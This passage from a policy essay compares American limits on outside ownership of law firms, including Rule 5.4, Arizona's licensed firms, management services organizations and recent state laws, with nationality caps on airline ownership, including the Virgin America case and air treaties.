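The ban grew out of court decisions and statutes from around 1900, when large corporations were hiring lawyers on salary, selling the lawyers' services to the public and keeping the fees. The American Bar Association (ABA) wrote a ban on fee-sharing into its ethics code in 1928. According to Teuton, the ABA wanted to stop large banks from taking over legal work, and probably also to stop lawyers from paying people to find them accident victims.

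The Kutak Commission, which drafted new ethics rules for the ABA before 1983, proposed letting non-lawyers own or manage law firms, provided the lawyers kept their independent judgment and the firm followed the usual rules on confidentiality, advertising and fees. The commission noted that people could see the ban as economic protectionism, and that corporations and government agencies already employed many lawyers who worked under non-lawyers. The ABA's delegates rejected the proposal. They doubted that non-lawyer managers would understand lawyers' ethical duties, and they worried that big companies would dominate the market, a concern that became known as the "fear of Sears", after the leading retailer of the time. They also cited harms to the profession that nobody could yet identify.

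By the late 1990s the large accounting firms were the more likely buyers. In 2000 another ABA commission recommended allowing multidisciplinary practices, in which lawyers share ownership and fees with other professionals, as long as the lawyers kept enough control to protect their independence. The delegates rejected the proposal that July by 314 to 106. Enron collapsed the next year, ruining its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had also sold it consulting services. Opponents of outside ownership still cite the case. One raised it in a 2025 comment to the District of Columbia's bar, and the District of Columbia Court of Appeals (2026) published a summary of the comment.

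The ABA's Commission on Ethics 20/20 ruled out stock market listings, passive outside investment and multidisciplinary practice from the start. Its working group proposed only that non-lawyers who worked in a firm be allowed to hold a minority of the firm's equity and votes. The commission dropped that proposal in 2012.

The last challenge began in 2011, when Jacoby & Meyers, a firm known for cheap legal services for ordinary people, brought a federal suit against the judges responsible for New York's rule. The firm said it had willing investors and would use their money to expand and lower its costs, and it argued that the ban violated its First Amendment rights. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled against it in 2017. The court doubted that a for-profit firm had the associational rights it claimed, and held that even if it did, the state's interest in independent lawyers justified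 the rule.

Lawyers decided the first three of these challenges with their own incomes at stake, so the ABA's votes are weak evidence that the rule protects clients. This financial interest also helps explain why better arguments did not change the result. The Washington Legal Foundation (2022), which publishes on business and legal policy, noted that ABA commissions had spent years studying ways to make legal services cheaper without any change to the ownership policy. APRL, an association of legal-ethics lawyers, proposed a revision of Rule 5.4 in its *Future of Lawyering Subcommittee's Report* (2024) and argued that the evidence did not support the usual fears about non-lawyer ownership.

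But the ABA controls only the model rule. A state court can drop the rule without the ABA's permission, as Arizona's eventually did.

### The arguments about independence and cost

The main argument for the rule is that a lawyer with an outside owner has to satisfy the owner as well as the client. Suppose an injured client can settle for $300,000 today or wait two years for a trial that might bring $600,000. The lawyer should recommend whichever suits the client. An investor that plans to sell its stake next year would prefer the settlement. An investor with hundreds of similar cases might prefer the trial, because a large verdict would lead to larger settlements in the others.

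The obvious reply is that a partner who is short of cash has the same reason to settle early as the investor does. *The unintended consequences of House Bill 26-1421*, a commentary in Law Week Colorado, argued that it is hard to imagine a structure that encourages profit-seeking more than the traditional partnership. Other ethics rules already require lawyers to use independent judgment, whoever owns the firm.

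Defenders of the rule reasonably reply that a partner can lose her licence for sacrificing a client's interests, while an investor who pressures her to do so doesn't face that penalty. The ban keeps the profits with the people who carry the professional risk. This still doesn't show that the ban is necessary, since a regulator could license the firm itself and vet its owners, as England does.

Critics mainly argue that the rule makes legal help scarce and expensive. Teuton cites a 2021 survey of 10,058 people in the United States. Of those surveyed, 66 percent had faced at least one legal problem in the previous four years, and they had resolved only 49 percent of those problems. In nearly 80 percent of civil cases, at least one side has no lawyer. The Beacon Center of Tennessee (2026), a free-market think tank, argued that outside capital would let firms invest in technology that lowers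 costs and expand into areas with few lawyers. Edward Adams and John Matheson argue similarly and add that competition would put pressure on existing firms, according to the abstract of their article in Legal Theory Blog's *Adams & Matheson on Nonlawyer Ownership of Law Firms* (2026).

These figures show that many people need cheaper help, but not that the ownership rule is why they lack it. A tenant facing eviction may be unable to pay any price that would give an investor a return. Investors could instead fund work that already pays well, and there are signs that they have.

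Critics also say that the rule exists to protect lawyers' incomes. Dave Johnson, who runs the firm Modern Family Law, told Colorado legislators that the state's trial lawyers simply did not want competition. But some of the rule's strongest supporters are the trial lawyers' usual opponents. ATRA (2026), a group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, joined business groups and organisations of defence lawyers in asking Tennessee to keep the ban. Insurers did the same, though they have their own interest in the ban because they expect outside money to fund more lawsuits and lead to larger awards against the companies they insure.

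Insurers argue that outside investors would finance many more lawsuits. If so, more people would get lawyers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that outside ownership would do nothing for access to legal help. Both claims can be true only if the extra lawyers go mostly to injury cases, where clients already pay nothing unless they win.

### Places that changed the rule

New South Wales let law practices incorporate and sell shares to outsiders from 2001, and the other Australian states followed. Slater and Gordon, an Australian personal injury firm, became the world's first listed law firm in 2007. Its lenders took control ten years later, after it lost heavily on a British acquisition. The case shows that outside capital can help a law firm make a very large and damaging acquisition, but it offers little evidence on whether outside owners interfere in clients' cases.

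The Legal Services Act 2007 allowed non-lawyers to own law firms in England and Wales, and regulators granted the first licences in 2011. Regulators license the firm as well as its lawyers, and must approve anyone who acquires a substantial stake. They can therefore act directly against the firm and its owners, which American disciplinary authorities generally can't do.

The District of Columbia has allowed some non-lawyer owners since 1991. The firm's sole purpose must be to provide legal services, and the non-lawyer owners must do professional work that helps it do so, which rules out a private equity fund. Sidley mentions a suggestion that the exception was meant for lobbyists and former officials whose connections would bring in business. In April 2026 the District's bar proposed changing "sole" purpose to "principal" purpose and requiring firms with non-lawyer owners to register and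 tell their clients. An earlier draft drew comments from only four people. In 35 years the exception has not grown into general outside ownership, which suggests that a narrow exception can last if it requires owners to do something that investors don't want to do.

Utah started a pilot programme in 2020 that waived both the ownership rule and some limits on who may give legal help. Its supreme court later excluded firms that sought only outside ownership. The number of participants fell from 39 in 2022 to 11 in April 2025, and many of those leaving planned to move to Arizona. The exclusion is weak evidence that outside ownership had harmed anyone, because the court was narrowing the programme to the waivers it cared about most.

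Arizona went furthest in loosening its rules, and investors quickly used its licences for alternative business structures (ABSs). Sidley reports that non-lawyers wholly owned 59 percent of the ABSs licensed in 2024 whose ownership is known. Bloomberg Government's *Law Firm Ownership Could Be Opened to Non-Lawyers in Tennessee* (2025) reports that the accounting firm KPMG, the investment group Fortress and the online legal companies LegalZoom and Rocket Lawyer have entered the states that loosened their rules.

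Each Arizona firm must appoint a compliance lawyer with real authority in the business. Under the Arizona Supreme Court's *Amending Arizona Code of Judicial Administration § 7-209* (2025), that lawyer must actively supervise the firm, audit its policies twice a year and report serious breaches to the state bar. Nobody may do this job for more than three firms. One person's licence therefore depends on the conduct of the whole firm. This deterrent is weaker than the old one because the owners choose the compliance lawyer and can presumably replace one who causes trouble.

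The same order raised the ownership stake that triggers individual vetting from 10 to 25 percent. Four investors with 24 percent each could now hold 96 percent of a firm without individual vetting, although anyone with authority over the firm's decisions still needs it.

Other changes have been smaller. Puerto Rico has allowed non-lawyers to own up to 49 percent of a law firm since January 2026 and will review the rule after three years. Washington State opened a pilot in late 2025 and had received two applications by March.

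### Evidence on complaints and access

The evidence on complaints is mildly reassuring. Jayne Reardon reported in a 2017 article, cited by Teuton, that complaints against lawyers in England and Australia had stayed level or fallen significantly since both countries allowed outside ownership. But she compared totals before and after the reforms, and other things that changed at the same time could also have affected them.

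In New South Wales, incorporated law practices had to set up management systems and assess themselves against the regulator's objectives. In a 2010 study, Christine Parker, Tahlia Gordon and Steve Mark found that complaints per lawyer fell by about two thirds after these self-assessments. Two of the three worked for the regulator, so they had some interest in the result. Lawyers also owned many of these practices, so the study supports supervising firms but is very weak evidence about the effect of investors.

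Teuton also cites a 2022 report by David Freeman Engstrom and colleagues at Stanford. They concluded that outside ownership did not appear to have lowered the quality of legal services in England and Wales, and found no ethics complaints against firms using Arizona's new rule. But Arizona had been licensing these firms for less than two years, and clients often learn that a lawyer served them badly only after their case ends.

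In February 2026 the *Arizona Republic* published an investigation that raised concerns about consumer protection and about companies that used Arizona licences to do business in states that still ban outside ownership. The next month Arizona's supreme court amended its rules to stress that an alternative business structure (ABS) must benefit people or entities in Arizona. The investigation does not settle whether ABSs treat clients worse than other firms do, because a newspaper can't measure how common such problems are.

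There is less evidence on access to lawyers. One person wrote to the Tennessee Supreme Court (2026) that injury and mass-tort litigation had become the main work of Arizona's ABSs. If that is right, outside capital has mostly gone to firms whose clients could already find a lawyer. It might still have made those lawyers better or cheaper, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Tennessee is the best recent example of a court weighing this record. In 2025 the Tennessee Supreme Court acknowledged that its restrictions on legal practice limit supply and raise costs, and asked whether to relax the ownership ban. The state bar answered that there was "scant, if any, empirical evidence" that outside ownership improves access. On October 2, 2026, the court kept the ban. According to *TN High Court Says 'No' to PE Ownership of Law Firms* (Rabb, 2026), the court wrote that it had not found enough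 need or support for a change and might return to the subject when it had more data.

The burden of proof mattered more here than the evidence. Nobody had shown that outside ownership helps poor clients or that it harms them on balance. Without such proof, a court that starts from the existing rule will keep it. Keeping the rule also makes data hard to get, because new evidence can come only from places that have already changed it.

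### How a management services organization works

Investors borrowed the management services organization (MSO) from medicine, where similar rules limit who may own a practice.

The lawyers keep the legal practice, its fees and the client records. The management services organization (MSO) buys most of the other assets and runs the rest of the business. Dykema's *Illinois Takes Aim at Legal MSOs* lists billing and office space among an MSO's usual services. Investors own all or part of the MSO, and the lawyers may own the rest. A long contract, the master services agreement, sets what the law firm pays the MSO.

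Suppose a law firm collects $20 million a year in legal fees. Investors pay its partners $15 million for the assets that move to the MSO, which costs $5 million a year to run. The firm could pay the MSO either a flat $7 million a year or 35 percent of its legal fees.

| | Ordinary year | Good year |
|---|---|---|
| Legal fees | $20 million | $30 million |
| MSO's profit with a flat fee | $2 million | $2 million |
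| MSO's profit with a 35 percent fee | $2 million | $5.5 million |

In an ordinary year the two contracts pay the same, but the percentage contract also gives investors a share of the firm's success, so it is a form of fee-sharing. Texas's ethics committee made this distinction in a 2025 opinion, which Sidley summarises. Lawyers and investors may both own an MSO, but it may not take a portion of the legal fees or influence the lawyers' judgment. Arizona's licensing rules similarly count a right to payments based on a law firm's revenue or profits as an ownership interest, even if the payments are for management services.

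The flat fee makes the MSO a worse investment than a share of the firm, but it's still an investment. The partners get $15 million now and give up $2 million a year. Economically, they have sold part of their future income, which is much of what the rule was supposed to prevent. The parties can also revise a flat fee from time to time, and if they raise it after each good year, it starts to work like a percentage fee.

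Investors can influence legal work without giving orders about any case. An MSO that runs a firm's advertising affects which clients come in, and one that sets the support staff budget affects how many cases a lawyer can prepare for trial. The firm also owes the MSO a flat fee whether or not it wins anything that month, so a firm with little cash has a reason to settle cases early. Any large fixed cost, including a bank loan, creates the same pressure, but lenders, unlike MSOs, don't usually run the firm's billing system too.

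The terms on ending the contract may matter most. Suppose the MSO owns the firm's name, phone numbers and software, and the lawyers can't compete for two years if they leave. The lawyers are free to ignore the MSO's advice on a case, but if the MSO walked away, they would have to rebuild their business. An actual control test like the one for airlines would cover this dependence, while a rule against fee-sharing mostly covers how the parties calculate the payment.

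Investors expect to profit from the structure. Mergers & Acquisitions' *The Next Roll-Up Target* (2026) described private equity firms as interested in a $400 billion legal market. The interest extends beyond injury firms. Sidley cites a November 2025 *Financial Times* report that McDermott Will & Schulte, a large corporate firm, was considering outside investment.

### The new laws in California, Illinois and Colorado

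Three states have passed laws since October 2025 to stop outside money from getting around Rule 5.4. California and Colorado mainly wanted to keep out firms with Arizona licences. An Arizona ABS can't open a branch in a state that follows Rule 5.4, but Sidley says it can still work there by referring cases to local lawyers for a share of their fees, getting a court's permission to appear in a particular case, using rules that allow temporary practice, or supplying temporary lawyers through a staffing company.

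| | California | Illinois | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | August 7, 2026 | August 12, 2026 |
| Main target | Fee-sharing with out-of-state ABSs | MSOs' power over lawyers | ABSs and other outside interests in legal fees |
| Main sanctions | Discipline; $10,000 per violation or triple damages | Discipline; $10,000 per violation or triple damages | Refunds to clients, forfeited payments, void contracts |
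| Expires | January 1, 2030 | No date | September 1, 2029 |

California's bill, AB 931, is the narrowest. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 6156* bars the state's lawyers from sharing fees with an out-of-state alternative business structure (ABS) unless they hold a licence in the ABS's state and earned the fees for work there under that state's law. It exempts contracts for a specific dollar amount, as long as no payment depends on referrals or on what a client recovers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee said the section writes an existing professional rule into statute. A constitutional challenge failed early, according to the National Law Review's *New California Law Prohibits Fee Sharing with Alternative Business Structures* (2026).

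The section does not mention MSOs, but CEB (2026), which publishes guides for California lawyers, told firms that an MSO whose pay depends on revenue or case outcomes violates AB 931, and that a flat fee is safest. That advice is sensible regardless of AB 931, because Rule 5.4 already forbids firms from sharing legal fees with non-lawyers.

Illinois limits an MSO's influence over a law firm as well as its fees. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0801* forbids an MSO to hire or fire lawyers, set their productivity targets, own client records or charge any fee based "directly or indirectly" on the law firm's revenue or profits. An MSO's contract may not stop lawyers from leaving to compete or from criticising the quality of the service. The law firm must also tell its clients about the MSO and the main terms of the deal. Of the three laws, this one comes closest to a control test,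 and it addresses several of the pressures that a flat fee leaves in place.

The act, however, exempts large corporate firms that bill by the hour. It covers firms with less than $300 million in annual revenue and firms that earn most of their money from contingent fees. Its wording leaves unclear whether a firm must meet both conditions, but a large firm that bills by the hour meets neither. Rule 5.4 still applies to such a firm, but the act's new limits and penalties don't. If the concern is that investors corrupt lawyers' judgment, it's hard to see why a firm's size should matter. The exemption makes more sense if it was a concession to get the bill passed, or if the bill's supporters cared mainly about injury litigation.

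Rich and Brahin (2026), in *HB 5487 Passes, Ushering in New Regulation of MSOs, ABS Models*, argue instead that the act is too broad. They say that it could penalise ordinary suppliers, such as a company that handles electronic evidence, and that it intrudes on the Illinois Supreme Court's exclusive power to regulate lawyers. They also expect properly structured MSOs to continue. Both work for Holland & Knight, which has built up a practice in MSO deals over the past year, according to Law360 Pulse's *Holland & Knight Builds Up Team As MSO Deal Demand Rises*. They read the text carefully, but their firm earns money when clients believe that MSOs are safe.

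Colorado's law has the broadest financial restrictions. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1421* (2026) bans almost any arrangement that gives a non-lawyer a financial interest in legal fees or a law firm's profits, whatever the parties call it. Management services organizations (MSOs) may still charge flat or hourly fees. Firms may still borrow against future fees and take outside funding for specific cases, if the funder's return is a multiple of the amount provided or a rate of interest.

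The law also changes who can enforce the ban. Clients can sue to recover their fees. If the attorney general has not sued within 60 days of hearing about an arrangement, a rival law firm that has lost revenue, or may lose it, can ask a court to stop the arrangement and order the money paid to the state. Disciplinary authorities seldom learn about these deals from clients, but competitors know about them and have a motive to act. They may also sue over harmless arrangements to hurt a cheaper rival.

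Colorado's Chamber of Commerce and its trial lawyers, who often fight each other, both supported the bill, which passed 33 to 2 in the Senate and 53 to 11 in the House, according to TSS Colorado's *Legislature passes bill to keep non-attorneys from funding Colorado law firms*. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2026) called the bill one of its priorities for the year. The trial lawyers had first asked the state's supreme court to rule on local firms' dealings with ABSs, but the court declined. Matt Soper, a Republican representative from a town with three law firms, objected that small firms would lose a source of money and the largest would benefit. The governor signed the bill on June 4 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

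None of the three states banned MSOs outright. Deal advisers told *Mergers & Acquisitions* in June that the Illinois rules would remove badly structured deals and make careful investors more respectable. They have an interest in saying so, but a later deal in California fits their prediction. *Local Law Firm Lands Private Equity Backing* (Welk, 2026) reported in November that Santa Monica-based Wood Smith Henning & Berman had become one of the largest national law firms to take private equity money through an MSO.

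In most states, Rule 5.4 therefore still bars non-lawyers from owning law firms or sharing their fees, but it no longer keeps investors out of the business. The new laws make the workaround less profitable, and in Illinois they also limit what investors can control. California's and Colorado's laws will expire within four years unless legislators renew them, while Rule 5.4 stays in force until a court changes it.

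## Nationality limits on airline ownership

A country that drops its limit on foreign ownership of airlines risks having its airlines turned away abroad, because most air treaties let other countries refuse a foreign-owned airline. An American state that drops its ban on outside owners of law firms doesn't depend on anyone else's consent in this way. People often cite the treaties to explain why airline caps have lasted, and they explain fairly well why many countries stop at 49 percent, but not why the United States applies its much lower limit even to airlines that fly only within the country.

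### National law and air treaties

In April 2026, the U.S. Code still limited foreigners to 25 percent of the votes in an American airline and required U.S. citizens to make up most of its management and actually control it. The European Union's Air Services Regulation requires member states or their nationals to own more than half of an airline and effectively control it. A Spanish investor may therefore buy all of a German airline, while an American investor must own less than half and may not control it.

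Treaties add a second layer of law. An airline needs permission from both governments to fly between two countries, so pairs of countries sign agreements on routes, and each names the airlines that may use them. A standard clause lets either country refuse or suspend an airline named by the other unless the other country or its nationals substantially own and effectively control it. *Skies Half Open* (Lee and Varottil, 2017) describes national law as the inner bolt of a double lock and the treaty clause as the outer one.

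The clause prevents treaty-shopping. Suppose Japan allows Thai airlines 50 flights a week to Tokyo and Malaysian airlines only 20. Without the clause, a Malaysian airline could buy a small Thai one and use Thailand's allowance, gaining flights that Malaysia had not negotiated with Japan.

The clause also makes it much less attractive for a country to repeal its own cap. Suppose a country does so, and a foreign airline offers to buy a carrier that earns $40 million a year at home and $60 million on foreign routes. The buyer expects to raise earnings by $15 million a year by sharing aircraft, maintenance and ticket sales. If treaty partners that account for a quarter of the foreign earnings withdraw their permission, the carrier loses $15 million a year, which cancels the gain. A one-in-four chance that every partner refuses produces the same expected loss.

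The partners may refuse but don't have to, and some would probably let the carrier keep flying. But their own airlines would be glad to lose a competitor, and their governments could ask for something in return for consent. Brian Havel, a scholar of aviation law whom Lee and Varottil quote, calls this "a kind of prisoner's dilemma". Each government would like its own airlines to be free to sell themselves to foreign buyers, while it keeps the right to refuse other countries' airlines that do the same.

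Air France's takeover of KLM in 2004 shows that airlines take the risk seriously. EU law would have let Air France buy all of KLM's shares with full voting rights. Instead, Air France took nearly all of the economic rights but only 49 percent of the votes. It left the remaining votes with the Dutch state and two Dutch foundations so that countries outside the EU would keep treating KLM as Dutch.

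Governments can rewrite the treaties, though slowly. In 2002 the EU's top court ruled against member states whose agreements with the United States protected only airlines owned by their own nationals. European governments then had to persuade partner countries to accept airlines with owners from any EU country. ICAO reports that some countries now use criteria other than the owners' nationality, such as an airline's principal place of business or which country regulates it.

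### Origins of the American cap

The American cap is older than the treaty clause. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required citizens to hold 51 percent of an airline's votes and two-thirds of its board seats, because Congress and the military wanted commercial aviation to supply trained pilots and spare aircraft in a war. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 raised the requirement to 75 percent of votes. By then, the cap was also meant to protect a young industry from foreign competition. The United States and Britain signed the first agreement with a nationality clause, Bermuda I, in 1946, and other countries used it as a model.

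The treaties therefore can't be why the United States adopted its cap, though they may have helped preserve it. From the early 1990s the United States signed *open-skies agreements*, which remove most government limits on routes and fares. Lee and Varottil point out that these agreements kept the nationality clause.

Supporters of the limits still make the military argument. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet programme, airlines commit aircraft to the Defense Department for emergencies. A contract could bind a foreign-owned airline to do the same, but if its owner's government opposed the war, that government might press the airline not to comply. This is a reasonable worry about airlines with large long-haul aircraft, but a poor reason to restrict a small airline that flies short domestic routes.

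### The attempt to reinterpret actual control

Congress left "actual control" undefined when it added the term to the statute in 2003. The Department of Transportation had at times barred foreign investors from having even a "semblance" of control. In November 2005 it proposed requiring U.S. citizens to control only an airline's founding documents, safety, security and military airlift.

An airline could have given a foreign investor control of almost everything else, as long as the investor's country had an open-skies agreement with the United States and gave Americans similar rights to invest in its airlines. When European airlines asked, the Department of Transportation confirmed that this included branding and the choice of aircraft and destinations.

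The proposal had a weakness that the department never fixed. Because the statute required citizens to be in actual control, the department added a condition in May 2006 that an airline's board or shareholders must be able to take back any power they delegated. But an investor who pays $200 million for a say over the route network wants a guarantee that the board can't cancel the arrangement a year later. Delta, which supported the proposal, called the condition "flatly inconsistent" with the aim of attracting foreign investment.

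Support for the rule change came mostly from struggling airlines that needed cash, such as United, and opposition from stronger ones, such as Continental, according to AviationPros' *Bush Administration Gives Up on Changing Airline Ownership Rule*. Continental and the pilots' union also used the treaty argument, warning that foreign governments might stop accepting airlines that had let foreigners make decisions. The department replied that U.S. citizens would still own and control these airlines, so their route rights were safe.

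British Airways and Virgin Atlantic joined the opponents in the second round of comments. They argued on legal and practical grounds, but they also had a commercial reason to object. The EU wanted the rule change as part of a wider air agreement that would give American airlines more access to London's Heathrow airport, where both British companies were well established.

Opposition in Congress mattered most. A bill from December 2005 stated that only legislation should make a major change to the meaning of "actual control" (U.S. Congress, 2005). In June 2006 the House of Representatives voted 291 to 137 to temporarily block the new rule. The leading opponents objected to foreign control of a security-sensitive industry and to a department changing decades-old law on its own (Office of U.S. Congressman Jerry Costello, *T&I Members Praise DOT Move on Airline Ownership Rules*, 2006).

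The department withdrew the proposal on December 5, 2006, a month after the Democrats won control of Congress. Fox News' *Bush Administration Withdraws Plan for More Foreign Control of U.S. Airlines* reports that Frank Lautenberg, a Democratic senator, credited his party's victory. That can't be the whole explanation, because Republicans controlled the House at the time of its June vote, and two of the four members who led the opposition there were Republicans.

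The department withdrew its proposal but didn't change its view. Its withdrawal notice called the existing interpretation obsolete and found that it served "no discernible policy interest". The airline restriction survived even though the department wanted to loosen it, because members of Congress were paying attention and had put the key words into the statute three years earlier. By contrast, the restriction on industrial loan companies (ILCs) weakened once regulators became willing to approve them.

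Foreign pressure was weaker than it looked. Business Travel News reported that Jacques Barrot, a vice president of the European Commission, called the abandoned rule "an essential element" of the air agreement, but the EU signed the agreement the following April.

### Virgin America

Three weeks after the withdrawal, the department judged Virgin America's application under the interpretation it had just called obsolete. The new airline, based on the British Virgin brand, had asked in December 2005 for a certificate to fly within the United States. On paper it complied with the law. A Delaware company called VAI Partners held 75 percent of the votes and named six of the nine voting directors. Virgin Group and two of its executives held the other 25 percent. The chairman and chief executive were Americans.

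The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2006) traced VAI's money to investment funds. Most of it came from Cayman Islands companies or from partnerships with at least one foreign partner, and the department traditionally treats such a partnership as wholly foreign.

This method can change whether an airline passes the ownership test. Suppose a fund holds 80 percent of an airline, and Americans supply 95 percent of the fund's money. Multiplying the two gives 76 percent American ownership, which is enough to pass. Under the traditional method, the fund's few foreign partners make it foreign, so its whole stake counts as foreign. The department had used multiplication for Hawaiian Airlines, but it reserved the method for cases where the foreign investors were passive and each held very little. It found that Virgin's role ruled out using the method.

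The department then considered actual control. Its inspector general had earlier listed seven factors that recur in such decisions: unusual voting rights, vetoes, buy-out clauses, equity, major contracts, loans, and family or business ties. Virgin America's application raised most of them. Richard Branson, Virgin's founder, had appointed Fred Reid as chief executive more than a year before the American investors arrived. The aircraft leases were nearly identical to those Virgin had negotiated. American Airlines and Delta calculated that Virgin had lent about $132 million while VAI had invested $10 million. The loans gave Virgin vetoes over some decisions, and the American investors bore little or no risk until the airline got its certificate. The department suspected that Virgin had brought them in to make the airline look American-owned.

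Virgin America revised its application within a month. The main changes and conditions appear in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2007):

| Source of Virgin's influence | Required change |
|---|---|
| 25% of votes | A trustee holds the shares and, in a conflict of interest, votes them in proportion to the other shareholders' votes |
| Three board seats | Two board seats |
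| A chief executive whom Branson chose | A new one with no past ties to Virgin |
| Vetoes in the loan agreements | Removed |
| A brand licence that restricted the airline's routes and operations | The airline may compete with Virgin Atlantic, and owes no royalties, where it does not use the Virgin name |

The American funds also had to shut foreign investors out of their stake in the airline. Virgin America accepted nearly all the conditions but asked to keep Reid, or at least keep him for another year. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Final Order* (2007), issued on May 18, gave the airline six months to replace him. The flight attendants' union argued that the airline would not exist without Virgin's money. The department agreed that Virgin had started and financed the airline, but found that Virgin would no longer control it.

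Virgin never held more than 25 percent of the votes, so a numerical cap could not have produced this result. Virgin still got much of what it wanted, including an American airline with its name on the aircraft, a quarter of the equity, and royalties.

When the owner of Alaska Airlines agreed to buy Virgin America in 2016, Branson wrote that he was sad about the sale but could not stop it, because the US Department of Transportation had made him take some of his shares in non-voting form.

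Competitors did much of the enforcement. Continental, American, Delta, United and US Airways all filed against Virgin America's application, and several demanded internal documents and pointed out the foreign money behind its funds. At the same time, Delta and United were asking the department to relax the control test, because they wanted foreign capital for themselves but not for a new competitor. Alaska petitioned for another inquiry in 2009 (AviTrader, *Alaska Airlines petitions U.S. DOT to investigate Virgin America's citizenship status*, 2009), and the department cleared a new ownership structure the following January (AviTrader, *Virgin America cleared for take off in 2010*, 2010). An airline's rivals can read its application and have experts to analyse it, whereas state bars seldom hear about forbidden law firm deals.

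### Ways around the limits

A foreign airline usually wants an American partner to connect passengers to and from its flights. KLM, for example, could fly from Amsterdam to Detroit but not carry people on to smaller American cities. An *alliance* solves this by letting each airline sell seats on the other's flights. The Department of Transportation can also grant the partners *antitrust immunity*, an exemption from the laws against collusion, which lets them set fares and schedules together and share revenue.

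Northwest and KLM received the first such immunity in 1993, when KLM already held a stake in Northwest. In 1992, the department had ruled that Northwest was still under American control, although the alliance let KLM influence Northwest's commercial decisions.

An immunised alliance can come close to a merger on the routes it covers. But the partners can't combine their fleets or workforces, the foreign airline gets no share of profits from purely domestic flights, and either side can eventually leave. Alliances weaken the demand for repeal, because the large airlines that could lobby for it most effectively already have much of the benefit of a merger.

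Financial investors get less. They can buy non-voting shares, within the department's 49 percent guideline for total foreign equity. These shares suit a pension fund that wants part of the profits, but they are nearly useless to an investor who wants to replace an airline's managers.

A customer can sometimes get what it needs from an airline by contract rather than ownership. The cargo airline ASTAR flew packages for the international delivery company DHL, under agreements that obliged DHL's network to use ASTAR's flights. Opponents argued that DHL controlled ASTAR. In *Order 2004-5-10* (2004), the U.S. Department of Transportation let stand a judge's finding that ASTAR was an American citizen. DHL earned its money from delivering parcels, so it needed reliable flights much more than an airline's profits.

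In Asia, foreign airlines often form joint ventures with local majority owners. The Malaysian airline AirAsia took 49 percent stakes in carriers in India, Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines. Lee and Varottil doubt that local shareholders with no experience of running airlines really control such companies, and they conclude that many governments have stopped looking closely. Where governments don't check, the foreign airline gets nearly everything a full owner would, except half of the profits.

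Hong Kong sets no cap on foreign shares in an airline but requires the airline to have its principal place of business there. In 2015 its licensing authority rejected Jetstar Hong Kong, in which a local company held 51 percent and Qantas and China Eastern held the rest. The authority required an airline to make its decisions on routes and prices independently in Hong Kong, which amounted to a test of actual control. Cathay Pacific, the dominant local airline, had objected to the application.

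### Brexit and the European review

Britain's exit from the EU meant that British shareholders in European airlines counted as foreign. From January 2021 Ryanair stopped all shareholders from outside the EU from voting, while easyJet suspended only as many votes as it needed to give EU holders a majority. The affected investors kept their dividends and could still sell their shares.

Suspending votes gives the remaining holders much more power. If EU nationals hold 40 percent of an airline's shares and only they can vote, investors with just over 20 percent of the company can win any ballot. This keeps control in Europe, but whether it satisfies a rule that also requires Europeans to own more than half of the airline is less clear.

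The European Commission has been reviewing the regulation for years. *Review of the Air Services Regulation* (2025), by the passengers' group EPF, lists a 2019 evaluation and two rounds of impact assessment up to 2023, after which the Commission started again to take account of the pandemic and a changed market. The latest public consultation closed in November 2025, according to CMS's *European Commission public consultation on the revision of the Regulation*. ERA (2026), which represents regional airlines, supported the review and asked the Commission to avoid excessive regulation.

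By July 2026 the Commission was planning to tighten the rule to keep investors from outside the EU from gaining de facto control of European airlines, according to *EU will Beteiligungsregeln für Airlinesektor straffen* (2026), an article on the German aviation site aero.de. EasyJet had already agreed to a takeover by the American investment firm Castlelake, and another investor was interested. Its shares reacted strongly to news of the Commission's plan. In November, the cabin crew association EurECCA asked the EU in *Who really controls Europe's airlines?* (2026) to keep the existing requirements and enforce them better.

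The timing is informative, because buyers had appeared with serious money and officials responded by looking for ways to strengthen the rule.

### Where countries loosened their caps

If treaties are what hold the caps in place, countries should free domestic-only airlines first, since those airlines have no foreign routes to lose.

| Country | Foreign limit, domestic-only airlines | Foreign limit, international airlines |
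|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, since 1988 | None | 49% |
| Australia, since 1999 | None | 49% |
| India, since 2016 | None for most investors; 49% for foreign airlines | Same, but treaties may require Indian ownership and control |
| Canada, since 2018 | 49% of votes | 49% of votes |
| Brazil, since 2018 | None | None in national law |
| Philippines, since 2022 | 40% constitutional cap no longer applies | 40% constitutional cap no longer applies |
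| Vietnam, 2026 proposal | 49%, up from 34% | 49%, up from 34% |

New Zealand and Australia fit the prediction. Virgin started an Australian airline, Virgin Blue, in 2000 with entirely British capital. To start one in the United States in 2007, by contrast, it had to give up a board seat and its chosen chief executive. Virgin Blue, by then renamed Virgin Australia, later moved its international flights into a separate, majority Australian-owned company so that foreigners could own most of the domestic business without putting the international routes at risk.

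Canada may follow. In 2025 its Competition Bureau recommended allowing full foreign ownership of airlines that fly only within the country, and raising the limit for a single foreign investor in other airlines from 25 to 49 percent. The bureau advises on competition but can't change the law.

India has restricted foreign airlines more than other foreign investors. It raised its general limit on foreign ownership from 40 to 49 percent, let foreign airlines buy up to 49 percent from 2012, and in 2016 removed the limit for investors that are not airlines. Treaties do not explain this distinction, since the usual clause treats a foreign fund and a foreign airline alike. Lobbying may explain it. Lee and Varottil describe how existing Indian airlines and their owners lobbied to make entry harder, and a foreign airline is the investor most likely to build a strong competitor.

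According to Vietnam Investment Review's *Government weighs higher foreign investment limit for local airlines* (2026), Vietnam's construction ministry wants to raise the cap on foreign ownership of airlines from 34 to 49 percent. The ministry reads "substantial ownership" in Vietnam's treaties as allowing foreigners no more than 49 percent. The treaties therefore explain why the proposed cap is no higher, but not the current cap, which Vietnam Airlines and Vietjet reportedly asked the government to keep. The justice ministry also advised caution. Demand may be modest in any case, since airlines have not used all the foreign investment the current cap allows. Japan's All Nippon Airways is the only foreign airline with a stake in a Vietnamese one, and its share of Vietnam Airlines has fallen from 8.7 percent to about 5.6 percent.

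Brazil and the Philippines do not fit the prediction. Brazil lifted its 20 percent cap on foreign ownership in December 2018, days after one of its largest airlines sought protection from creditors. The change applied to both domestic and international airlines. In 2022, the Philippines passed a law that removed airlines from the category of "public utilities", in which its constitution caps foreign ownership at 40 percent.

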